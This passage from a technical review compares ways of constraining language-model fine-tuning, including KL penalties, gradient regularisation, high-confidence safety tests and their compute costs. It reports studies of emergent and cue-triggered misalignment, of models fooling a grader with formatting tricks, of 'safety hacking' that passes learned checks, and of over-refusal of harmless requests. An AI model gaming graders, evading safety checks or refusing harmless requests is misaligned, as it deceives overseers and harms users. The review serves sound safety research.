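The best evidence that staying close to the starting model preserves something useful concerns skills the model already has. Lambert points out that the correlations reported earlier between KL divergence and forgetting are surprising, because researchers measured the divergence on the new task, yet it predicted forgetting on old tasks.

To go beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set of correct answers in their digit-recognition experiment would require the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, and used it for supervised training. Supervised training usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but with these answers it did better than reinforcement learning. When they trained a model by supervised learning to imitate one produced by reinforcement learning, it showed the same trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting.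 This trade-off evidently depends on the distribution the model learns, not on the algorithm used to train it.

*Retaining by Doing* also found that supervised training on responses generated through reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. It found a looser link between divergence and forgetting, perhaps partly because it estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

### Emergent misalignment

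Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm to someone who asks an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a KL penalty prevents this.

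They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about programming, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples from each. The training loss was the ordinary supervised loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the same training examples. They then asked the models eight general questions, each in three formats, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses.

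They compared the penalty with mixing in safe examples equal to 5% of the training data. The best version of this mixing left out refusals and used examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned responses to general questions, then to questions in the training domain. The second percentage shows how much of the behaviour in the training data the model learned.

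| Training data | 7B, no defence | 7B, KL penalty | 7B, safe examples | 32B, no defence | 32B, KL penalty | 32B, safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0, 51.6 | 0.4, 25.7 | 0.3, 52.8 | 4.2, 56.7 | 0.0, 23.2 | 0.3, 54.6 |
| Legal | 25.3, 22.7 | 2.2, 8.7 | 0.8, 21.7 | 40.8, 31.3 | 5.8, 7.7 | 4.0, 27.2 |
| Medical | 19.8, 51.7 | 1.6, 35.8 | 1.5, 52.4 | 35.4, 64.3 | 2.5, 37.7 | 7.9, 59.2 |
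| Security | 26.3, 16.8 | 2.0, 6.6 | 1.3, 18.2 | 40.8, 25.3 | 2.9, 6.3 | 5.7, 22.0 |

For the smaller model trained on legal advice, the penalty cut misalignment on general questions by 91%, from 25.29% to 2.21%. It also cut misaligned answers about law by 62%, so the model learned less from the training data, which may explain part of the protection. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misalignment usually rises as the loss on the narrow training data falls, and that this held when they changed the learning-rate schedule.

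Adding safe examples to the training data preserved nearly all of the narrow learning and reduced general misalignment about as much as the penalty did. On the larger model, the penalty did better on three of the four datasets, but safe examples equal to 20% of the training data beat it on all except code. The penalty's one clear advantage was in the smaller model, where at most 2.3% of general responses were incoherent, compared with 11% to 15% with the selected safe examples.

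A weaker penalty did not reliably preserve learning while preventing misalignment. With a coefficient of 0.03, the smaller model trained on insecure code still learned almost all of the narrow task, and only 0.5% of its general responses were misaligned. With the same coefficient, training on legal advice left 18.4% of general responses misaligned. Raising the coefficient to 0.3 removed almost all of that misalignment, but the model then learned almost nothing from the data.

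Kaczér and colleagues also tested how the penalty affected learning on harmless tasks. One task was an invented form of arithmetic in which the symbols change meaning, so that + might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three versions with altered symbols. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before fine-tuning.

This result is harsher than would be expected from a penalty of this size. With a coefficient of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives the correct next token a probability of about two thirds, even if the original model gives it a probability of one in a million. The failure may depend on how the training code scaled the penalty, or on that particular run.

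On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model scored 44.6% and the ordinary one 41.6%. With reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, and a coefficient of 1 lowered it to 61.3%, below the 66.3% the model scored before training. Training with 5% safe examples gave 91.3%. The penalty's effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task, and school mathematics may not be typical of what customers want to teach a model.

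The mathematics figures average three runs, but the main misalignment results and the arithmetic results come from single runs. A second table in the paper gives 2.96% instead of 2.21% for the same penalty on legal advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates depend strongly on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways. The drop from 25% to 2% is too large to be noise, but noise may well explain the small differences between the best defences.

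The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but very little further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one domain only, and is more stable. On this account, ordinary training tends to move the model out of the state in which the penalty held it. A customer who fine-tunes such a model again without the penalty could undo the protection by accident.

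### Gradient regularisation

A model can also avoid a reward model's errors without staying close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues argue that many errors appear as sharp peaks, where a tiny change in a response greatly raises its reward. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, much of a sudden jump must be error. They therefore maximise

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

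where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the restraint. The second term, called gradient regularisation, steers training toward flat regions. To estimate its effect, they compute the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights.

They compared this with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models and tuned the strength of both. In the first task, a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences scored answers to general instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano then judged the results against reference answers. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model marked answers to school mathematics problems during training, and the final test checked answers against the correct ones.

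| Task and measure | Model size | Before | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, win rate | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, win rate | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, win rate | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

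Without any restraint, the smaller mathematics model learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation outperformed the KL penalty in every comparison. It also did best when a program checked the answers, reaching 56.2% and 75.7% at the two model sizes. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. Reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate of the three reward models.

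The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, but a language model chooses discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularisation could favour an error that forms a broad plateau instead of a sharp peak. This may be why the method failed against the planted loophole in Deng and colleagues' experiment, since a loophole that works on every problem need not form a sharp peak.

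### Which failures closeness prevents

Failures that require many improbable tokens produce a large KL divergence from the starting model. Always producing the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found, for example, would give a divergence of about 1,340 nats. This is why the penalty is good at preventing the nonsense, repetition and stray characters it was originally meant to stop.

A failure can occur at a small KL divergence when one unusual choice leads into text that is likely under the reference model. The silent teacher needed at most 20 nats for a whole conversation. Harmful compliance can need even less, because a model that opens with "Sure" is then likely to continue with the answer. If the reference model already complies with a harmful request 35% of the time, always complying requires a divergence of 1.05 nats.

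Whether a KL penalty prevents a behaviour depends on whether training rewards it, as well as on how much divergence it requires. Emergent misalignment also requires little divergence, as raising the rate of misaligned responses from the original model's 0.08% to 25% needs only 1.2 nats. Yet a modest penalty largely prevented it, probably because nothing in the training data rewarded bad answers to general questions. When the reward favours the bad behaviour, as in the silent-teacher experiment, the model can gain reward by using whatever divergence the developer allows. A KL penalty is therefore much better suited to limiting side effects of training than to stopping a behaviour that the reward encourages and the reference model already shows.

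## Whether a limit measured on sample prompts holds elsewhere

To enforce an explicit limit, a developer needs a sample of prompts and a way to score the responses. A model that meets the limit can still behave badly if the sample missed failures by chance, the score does not measure real harm accurately, or people use the model in ways the sample does not represent.

The experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab are open to all of these problems. Their safety examples, harmful training data and 700 test prompts all came from one dataset, BeaverTails, and the classifier they used to judge the responses came from the same project. They kept the test prompts separate from the training prompts, but if BeaverTails has no examples of some kind of harm, neither the constraint nor the test covers it.

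### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer draws 700 prompts independently from those the model will meet in use, and the model responds acceptably to all of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{700}$. The largest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/700} \approx 0.43\%$$

The 95% upper confidence bound on the model's failure rate is therefore 4,300 failures per million replies. When a test of $n$ prompts produces no failures, this bound is about $3/n$, so a developer who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

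Entesari and Fazlyab's models still had harm rates between about 30% and 79% under the constraint. A measured rate of 34% from a sample of 700 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Domingues and colleagues note that tests for emergent misalignment use anywhere from fewer than ten questions to about fifty. Sampling a hundred answers to each of eight questions gives a precise failure rate for those eight, but little information about how the model would answer other questions.

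### Choosing a model by its test score

The 0.43% bound holds only if the developer did not use the test prompts to train or choose the model. Suppose a developer tests 50 candidate models, each with a true failure rate of 0.5%, and their failures are independent. Each has a 3% chance of passing all 700 prompts, but the chance that at least one passes is 78%. To keep 95% confidence in whichever model passes, the developer has to allow for all 50 attempts, which raises the bound from 0.43% to 0.98%.

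Training on the test prompts is worse, because every update fits the model to them. A method that computes its safety gradient from a set of examples can therefore meet the limit on those examples but break it on similar ones.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the selection problem that arises when a developer estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the least constrained one that looks safe. The developer will tend to pick a policy whose risk the estimate understates. The method starts from a trusted policy and limits how many times more likely any response can become under a new policy. If the trusted policy fails 0.1% of the time, a cap of 5 keeps the new policy's failure rate at or below 0.5%.

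That simple bound is often stricter than necessary, so the method estimates the risk at each cap by reweighting responses recorded from the trusted policy. It searches from tighter caps to looser ones and requires the estimated risk at every cap along the way to stay within the limit, with an allowance for sampling error. During use, a sampler enforces the chosen cap by rejecting some of the new policy's responses.

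Prinster and colleagues prove that this controls the expected loss with a finite sample. They assume that losses are bounded and vary smoothly, that replacing one data point barely changes the chosen cap, and that the environment stays the same. They tested the method on tasks including medical question answering and the design of biological molecules.

### High-confidence training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a final test to constrained training. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses the Seldonian framework, an approach set out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) in which an algorithm may decline to return a solution. It has three stages:

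1. Set aside some prompts for the safety test and train on the rest.
2. Train with a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but under a stricter limit, $\bar c + K s \le \tau$. Here $\bar c$ is the average cost, $s$ its standard deviation and $\tau$ the threshold.
3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts, score them with the cost model, and return the trained model only if

$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

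where $m$ is the number of held-out prompts and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. For a permitted error rate $\delta$ of 10%, $t$ is about 1.3. Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 5 and the threshold is zero. With 4,000 prompts the upper bound is −0.4 and the model passes. With 100 prompts the bound is about 0.14, so the algorithm returns no model.

The stricter training limit makes a pass more likely. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues set $K = 4t/\sqrt{B} + 2t/\sqrt{m}$, where $B$ is the batch size and $m$ is the number of held-out prompts. The multipliers of 4 and 2 allow for the many comparisons that training makes on the same data. With 64 responses per batch and 4,000 held-out prompts, the average cost must be about 0.7 standard deviations below the threshold.

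By the theorem, the probability that the procedure returns a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this is a weaker guarantee than a 90% chance that a returned model is safe. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, up to 10% of runs would pass the test, and every model that passed would be unsafe.

The guarantee also assumes independent prompts, the same mix of prompts in testing and use, and an average cost that follows a normal distribution. Rare, severe harms can break the last assumption. Suppose nearly every response has a cost of −1, but one in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000. The true average is about +1, but a test of 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of producing no severe responses, in which case the model would pass easily. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume normality, but it needs a known maximum cost.

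In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and $\delta$ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this result would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the guaranteed 10%, but they reused data through resampling. Every candidate model passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe one.

A second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result came from a single run.

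The theorem limits an average, which can hide a few very harmful responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the whole distribution of costs. The new model's responses may exceed any given cost no more often than a reference policy's responses do. This covers severe responses, but the limit is loose if the reference policy often produces harmful ones.

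### Errors in the cost score

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct a faulty score. HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the score that a learned cost model assigns, which may differ from real harm.

The size of the error depends on the judge and on the subject. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, compared a language-model judge with human judgements on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe (1.6%) and flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe (13.7%).

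Other judges did much worse when conditions changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses to adversarial prompts. The judges were consistently poor at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones, and for Llama 3.1 8B their individual scores had no consistent relationship with human ratings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models recognise violent content fairly well but are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

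Safety boundaries learned from data are also less accurate on some topics than others. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), a boundary with several flat faces classified examples about drug abuse with 93% to 94% accuracy on three models, but examples about misinformation with 72% to 76% accuracy. A boundary with only one face was 50% to 56% accurate on misinformation, hardly better than guessing.

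Training can amplify the effect of a cost model's small error rate. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the cost model misses one in twenty of those, so 0.5% of all responses are harmful but appear safe. If the missed responses earn 2 points more reward than safe ones and the KL penalty's $\beta$ is 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a missed response relative to a safe one by $e^4$, or about 55. Even if every response the cost model flags were banned, 23% of responses would then be harmful, and the cost model would detect none of them.

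*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines "safety hacking" as selecting a response that passes a learned safety check but breaks the true limit. The risk depends on how often the reference policy produces such responses and how highly the reward model scores them. In the same example, if the harmful responses the check missed always scored highest, generating 100 responses and keeping the best that passed would return a harmful one 39% of the time.

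This is the same over-optimisation seen with proxy rewards, applied to the cost. A constraint can still help despite it, since human evaluators found Safe RLHF's final model less harmful than the original. GPT-4, which was not used in HC-RLHF's training, judged HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29. These checks suggest real improvement, but they do not measure how much harm the cost models missed.

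### Over-refusal

A judge that flags safe responses makes the enforced region smaller than the intended one. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are really harmful and the judge has *SARSteer*'s error rates. The judge will flag about 14.5% of responses, nearly all of them harmless. If the developer limits flagged responses to 1%, the nearest acceptable policy removes 12.6 percentage points of harmless responses along with 0.9 points of harmful ones.

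The lost replies follow a pattern. *SARSteer*'s annotators found that the judge reacted to a response's topic and overlooked its content. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* similarly criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for penalising certain terms whatever the context. A model trained against such a score can learn to refuse both a nurse who asks about overdoses and someone who wants to cause one.

A test set of only harmful requests cannot show whether the region of acceptable behaviour is too narrow, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The developer also has to measure refusals on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the earlier HIPO experiment, supervised fine-tuning made the region too narrow, and the model refused more than a quarter of harmless requests.

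A cautious limit does not have to make a model less useful. HC-RLHF uses a stricter training limit than Safe RLHF, but GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's more helpful on 30.

### New tasks, languages and situations

The driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues is the clearest test of a behavioural limit in unfamiliar conditions. They trained with a target of 99% for each constraint, then tested on unseen real scenes and on synthetic scenes in which the car started from a disturbed position and had to recover. The table gives the percentage of plans that met each constraint:

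| Constraint | Constrained GRPO, real | Constrained GRPO, synthetic | PPO with multipliers, real | PPO with multipliers, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 95.7 | 85.3 | 98.6 | 89.5 |
| Stays on drivable area | 92.8 | 83.0 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Correct direction | 98.9 | 89.7 | 99.4 | 91.2 |

In the synthetic scenes, Constrained GRPO's plans left the drivable area 17% of the time. This exceeded the 1% limit but was lower than the starting model's 24%, so part of the improvement carried over to the new conditions.

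How well a defence works for language models also varies with the model and the task. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, where half the training data was harmful, Safe LoRA kept harm close to its starting level on sentiment and news classification. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA failed completely on the same two tasks with a Qwen2.5 model, even though only 10% of the training data was harmful.

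Evidence on unseen kinds of harm is more encouraging but mostly concerns other methods. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a training-data filter built without any examples of privacy violations. When the fine-tuning data then included such examples, fine-tuning with the filter still preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Two other studies used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), steering built from seven categories of harm raised the success rate of a Qwen3 model's defences on seven other categories from 94.07% to 95.57%, or 21 fewer failures in 1,400 prompts. *SEDATE* (2026) reports gains in languages not used to build the method, though they were somewhat smaller than in the languages used. Neither result shows that a constraint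 on fine-tuning would transfer equally well.

A limit on single replies also gives weaker protection over a long conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 replies is harmful. The constrained-training experiments on language models described so far score one reply at a time, so they do not test whether failures become more likely as a conversation goes on.

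### Failures that depend on a cue

A model can pass a test because the prompts lack the cue that triggers its bad behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked eight general questions, first alone and then with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

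| Model | Questions alone, up to 90% insecure code | With coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The cue for misaligned answers can be ordinary. After training on data that was one-fifth poisonous fish recipes and otherwise normal recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

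These results cast doubt on mixing in safe examples, one of the defences described earlier. Kaczér and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated misaligned answers to general questions, but some of the misaligned behaviour may remain and appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. A KL penalty could have the same weakness, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test one.

Further training on good examples worked better. GPT-4o was first trained on insecure code alone. Training it further on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% on the plain questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt.

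A short test can also miss whole types of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and compared the usual eight questions with a set of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset produced an average score of zero on the eight questions but moved the deception rate 31% of the way from its starting value to the worst possible rate. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, measured on the same scale. Language models judged these responses too, so the larger test covers more behaviour but does not make the scoring more reliable.

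### What explicit limits still offer

Supporters of explicit limits can reply that a developer can find and correct these faults. An outside auditor can check a stated limit with new prompts and a different judge. If the auditor finds a failure, such as the response to the coding prompt, the developer can add similar prompts to the constraint.

Keeping a model close to a reference policy provides no such list to inspect, and the distance between them does not reveal faults the reference already has.

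However, a developer can extend a limit only to failures that someone has found. Prompts added to training can no longer serve as held-out tests, so each extension requires new ones. An auditor can also run the same tests on a model trained with a KL penalty. The ability to audit is therefore a strong reason to measure the finished model's behaviour, but a weaker reason to prefer a particular training method.

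## What each method costs in compute and memory

Restraining a model during training adds work to every update, whereas an audit happens once, after training. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) divides an ordinary GRPO update into three stages. An inference engine generates a group of responses to each prompt, a forward pass calculates the current model's probability for each response token, and a backward pass calculates the gradient. The backward pass often needs the most memory because it uses intermediate results from every layer for every token.

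By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the training part of an update takes three times as much as a forward pass alone. With LoRA it takes about twice as much, because LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

The table shows what each method adds to an update. The last column gives the largest model, by total parameter count, among the runs covered so far.

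| Method | Extra forward passes | Extra backward passes | Extra stored tensors | Extra models or responses | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | None | None | 1 number per token | None | About 670B |
| KL penalty | 1, through the reference | None | 1 number per token | Reference model, unless using LoRA | About 670B |
| TRPO | 1 per line-search trial | About 10 | About 4 vectors as long as the weights | None | 33,500 weights |
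| DPPO, top-K | None | None | About 20 entries per token | None | 30B |
| TROLL | None | None | Up to 65 entries per token | None | 14B |
| Explicit limits | 1 through the cost model | None, or 1 for a second value network | 1 multiplier per limit | Cost model, sometimes a second value network | 7B |
| Half-space projection | 1 on safety examples | 1 on safety examples | 1 gradient | None | 9B, LoRA only |
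| Subspace projection, fixed | None | None | A few directions per layer | None | 9B |
| Subspace projection, refreshed | A few at each refresh | A few at each refresh | Several vectors as long as the weights | None | 8B |
| SCPO | Only those in the safety tests | None | A set of recent updates | At least 2 rounds of test responses | Small control network |

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping needs the probability that each sampled token had when the model generated it. The inference engine has already calculated these probabilities, and storing them takes 4 bytes per token, or 33 kilobytes for a response of 8,192 tokens.

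Many systems still recalculate these probabilities with the training engine, which takes another forward pass. Qi and colleagues say skipping this pass saves about 25% of training compute, which matches the rule of thumb, since the pass is one unit out of four. Skipping it is also safer, since their training collapsed when they measured the limit from recalculated probabilities.

A KL penalty requires running the responses through the reference model. The usual estimate needs only one number per token, but the reference model itself takes more memory. A frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 GB at 16-bit precision. Full fine-tuning of the same model with the Adam optimiser typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB, before counting intermediate results.

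LoRA removes the need for a separate copy of the reference model because, as Kaczér and colleagues point out, switching off the adapter restores the reference. They call the training overhead negligible, which is true of memory but understates the extra compute. By the rule of thumb, the reference pass increases the arithmetic by about half for a supervised LoRA step and a third for a full fine-tuning step. The relative increase is smaller in reinforcement learning, where generating the responses often takes longer than training on them.

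Both clipping and KL penalties work with large models. Kaczér and colleagues used a KL penalty to train models with up to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers used both methods to train a mixture-of-experts model with about 670 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are used for each token.

### TRPO's repeated products

TRPO multiplies the Fisher information matrix by one vector at a time without forming the full matrix, which would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Each product takes about as much compute as a gradient, so ten products, a common number, would raise the training compute for an update from 3 units to about 33. Estimating the products from a tenth of the batch would reduce that to about 6.

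Memory use is harder to reduce. The iterative solver keeps about four vectors the size of the model's weights, which take up 128 GB at 32-bit precision for an 8-billion-parameter model. The line search then needs a forward pass over the batch for each step length it tries, whereas PPO uses neither the solver nor the line search.

### Storing next-token distributions

A trust region over the whole next-token distribution compares the new distribution with the one that generated the response, so the system must keep the old distributions until it finishes every update on the batch.

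With Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, storing a 16-bit score for each one at every position of an 8,192-token response takes

$$8{,}192 \times 151{,}936 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.5 \text{ GB}$$

If the system keeps only 64 tokens at each position, it also has to record which tokens they are. A 16-bit number can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, so each token's identity takes 4 bytes and its score another 2:

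$$8{,}192 \times 64 \times 6 \text{ bytes} \approx 3 \text{ MB}$$

For a batch of 256 such responses, the totals are 637 GB and 0.8 GB. The larger total would fill eight 80 GB GPUs, leaving no room for the model.

DPPO's top-K form with 20 tokens needs about 1 MB of memory per response, and its binary form needs no more memory than clipping. A system that skips the recalculation pass also needs an inference engine that can return the top 20 probabilities, not just the sampled token's. Qi and colleagues describe the overhead of both forms as small but give no measurements. Their largest runs used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that activates about 3 billion parameters per token, and they ran the clipping baselines at the same size.

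### TROLL's measured overhead

Becker and colleagues used four A100 GPUs to measure one training iteration with TROLL and one with clipping on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They cut every response to 256 tokens so that length differences would not affect the comparison.

For the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, memory per GPU rose by 7.1%, 5.5% and 4.6%, which was between 1.6 and 1.8 GiB each time. Running time rose by 54%, 17% and 9%, respectively.

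The projection works on the vocabulary, which is the same size for all three models, so the time it adds should not depend on the number of weights. The results for the two larger models are consistent with this, at 7.3 and 7.8 extra seconds per iteration. The smallest took 16.7 extra seconds, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the model being too small to keep the GPUs busy. If an iteration with a 14-billion-parameter model took three times as long as with the 4-billion one, an extra 7.8 seconds would lengthen it by about 3%.

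These figures include the effect of preparing 1,024 positions at a time, which freed about 0.7 GiB of memory per GPU and added roughly one to two seconds.

TROLL used an extra 6.3 GiB of memory across the four GPUs for the 4-billion-parameter model. Storing full distributions for the same responses at 32-bit precision would have taken 296 GiB, nearly twice the GPUs' combined memory. Most of the 6.3 GiB must be temporary working space, because storing even 64 entries per token would take well under 1 GiB.

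The measurement may overstate TROLL's overhead in normal training. Becker and colleagues set the KL limit very low to keep the model near its initial state, which probably made TROLL project far more than the usual one token in a thousand. Their largest training run used a model with 14 billion parameters, and its plot of success against running time shows no significant slowdown.

### Cost models and value networks

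Enforcing an explicit limit requires a way to score violations. Safe RLHF uses a learned cost model, which is frozen during this stage, like the reference model. A cost model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 GB and adds one forward pass per response. The policy doesn't generate extra text, because the reward and cost models score the same responses.

Enforcing the limit can take much more memory with PPO, because it may need a second value network to predict future costs instead of rewards. Training a 7-billion-parameter value network takes about 112 GB at 16 bytes per weight, eight times as much as the frozen cost model. GRPO has no value networks, so constrained versions of it don't need this extra memory.

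The limits that take the least compute need no learned model. LACONIC only counts tokens, and a program can check whether a database query runs. HIPO takes much more compute because it queries a much larger model twice for every response. The multipliers take almost no memory, since each is a single number. The largest language models in the experiments on explicit limits had about 7 billion parameters, although nothing in the arithmetic rules out larger ones.

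### The second gradient

A penalty method can add the task loss and the safety loss and run one backward pass on the sum. Half-space projection depends on how far the two gradients conflict, so it must compute them separately and hold one in memory while it computes the other.

Entesari and Fazlyab measured the half-space correction on one A100 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and LoRA. It raised the time per step from 137 to 282 milliseconds and memory use from 14.5 to 16.7 GB. The time roughly doubled, as one would expect from processing a second batch of the same size. Over the 2,000 steps of one of their runs, the correction adds less than five minutes.

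Other defences had quite different costs in the same test:

- SafeGrad took 335 milliseconds and 26.1 GB. Its safety loss compares full next-token distributions with the original model's, and a second copy of the model would by itself account for 8 GB of the increase.
- AsFT, which penalises the part of an update outside a chosen direction, took 526 milliseconds but only 16.1 GB.
- Lisa, which alternates between fine-tuning and safety phases, took 139 milliseconds. It was almost free, but in the main sentiment experiment it let the rate of harmful responses rise by 14 percentage points.

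The half-space method does not need the reference model during training. It uses only the original log-probability of each safe answer, and for 5,000 answers those numbers fit in 20 kilobytes.

The size of the stored gradient changes most between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters that Entesari and Fazlyab used have 18.9 million weights, so an extra 16-bit gradient takes 38 MB. In full fine-tuning it would take 16 GB, adding about an eighth to the 128 GB that training already needs. Large training systems split the weights among GPUs, and each GPU could compare its share of the gradients and pass on a single number. Full fine-tuning therefore looks feasible, but Entesari and Fazlyab tested only LoRA, on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

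Their alternative with an adaptive multiplier avoids the second backward pass because it adds the weighted safety loss to the other losses. It therefore takes the same time to run as a standard penalty, although it still has to process the safety examples.

### Fixed and refreshed subspaces

Safe LoRA works entirely outside the training loop, and SaLoRA adds only a one-time decomposition and a fixed matrix product. Entesari and Fazlyab ran both on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

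The compute and memory needed for projection depend on how it is implemented. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a full projection matrix has 16.8 million entries, and multiplying it by an update of the same size takes 69 billion multiplications. If the protected subspace has 32 directions, the code can store only those directions, in 131,000 entries, and use them to project the update with about 1.1 billion multiplications. Large matrix products at every step may explain why AsFT was so slow despite needing no second gradient.

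OGPSA needs more compute because it repeatedly recomputes the gradients that define its protected directions. Sun and colleagues report that supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes without OGPSA and 2 hours 56 minutes with it, an increase of 61%. Mixing in general training data, the usual way to protect a model's abilities, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

Sun and colleagues attribute the extra time to the recomputed gradients, but these can explain only part of it, because OGPSA processed only 11% more tokens than ordinary training (4.39 million compared with 3.97 million). Much of the remaining time probably went on the projection. Each direction it uses has as many entries as the model has weights, so for a 7-billion-parameter model, two directions take about 30 GB at 16-bit precision, and every update has to read them. The models they tested had up to 8 billion parameters.

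### Testing candidate updates

SCPO's projection takes little compute because it only finds the best combination of a few recent updates. It has one unknown per stored update, regardless of how many weights the network has. Each stored update would take 16 GB for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, or 38 MB for the adapter described above.

The safety tests take the most compute. In Cao and colleagues' algorithm, each iteration tests the ordinary update to learn how it would affect safety, then tests the projected update at least once.

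Two tests per step would double the earlier estimate for one of Entesari and Fazlyab's runs, to 2.8 million responses. At up to 512 tokens each, these could total 1.4 billion tokens, which would take a GPU generating 10,000 tokens per second about 40 hours. The run's ordinary training steps take less than five minutes. In Cao and colleagues' own small experiments, a test takes almost no time.

### Why exact projection is out of reach

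The projection of a response distribution onto a behavioural limit has a simple formula, the exponential tilt. Projecting the weights exactly would mean finding the acceptable weights closest to the current ones, which is far harder.

The acceptable region in weight space is not convex, so a search for the nearest acceptable point can stop at a boundary point that is closer than all its neighbours but not the closest overall. No practical test would detect this error.

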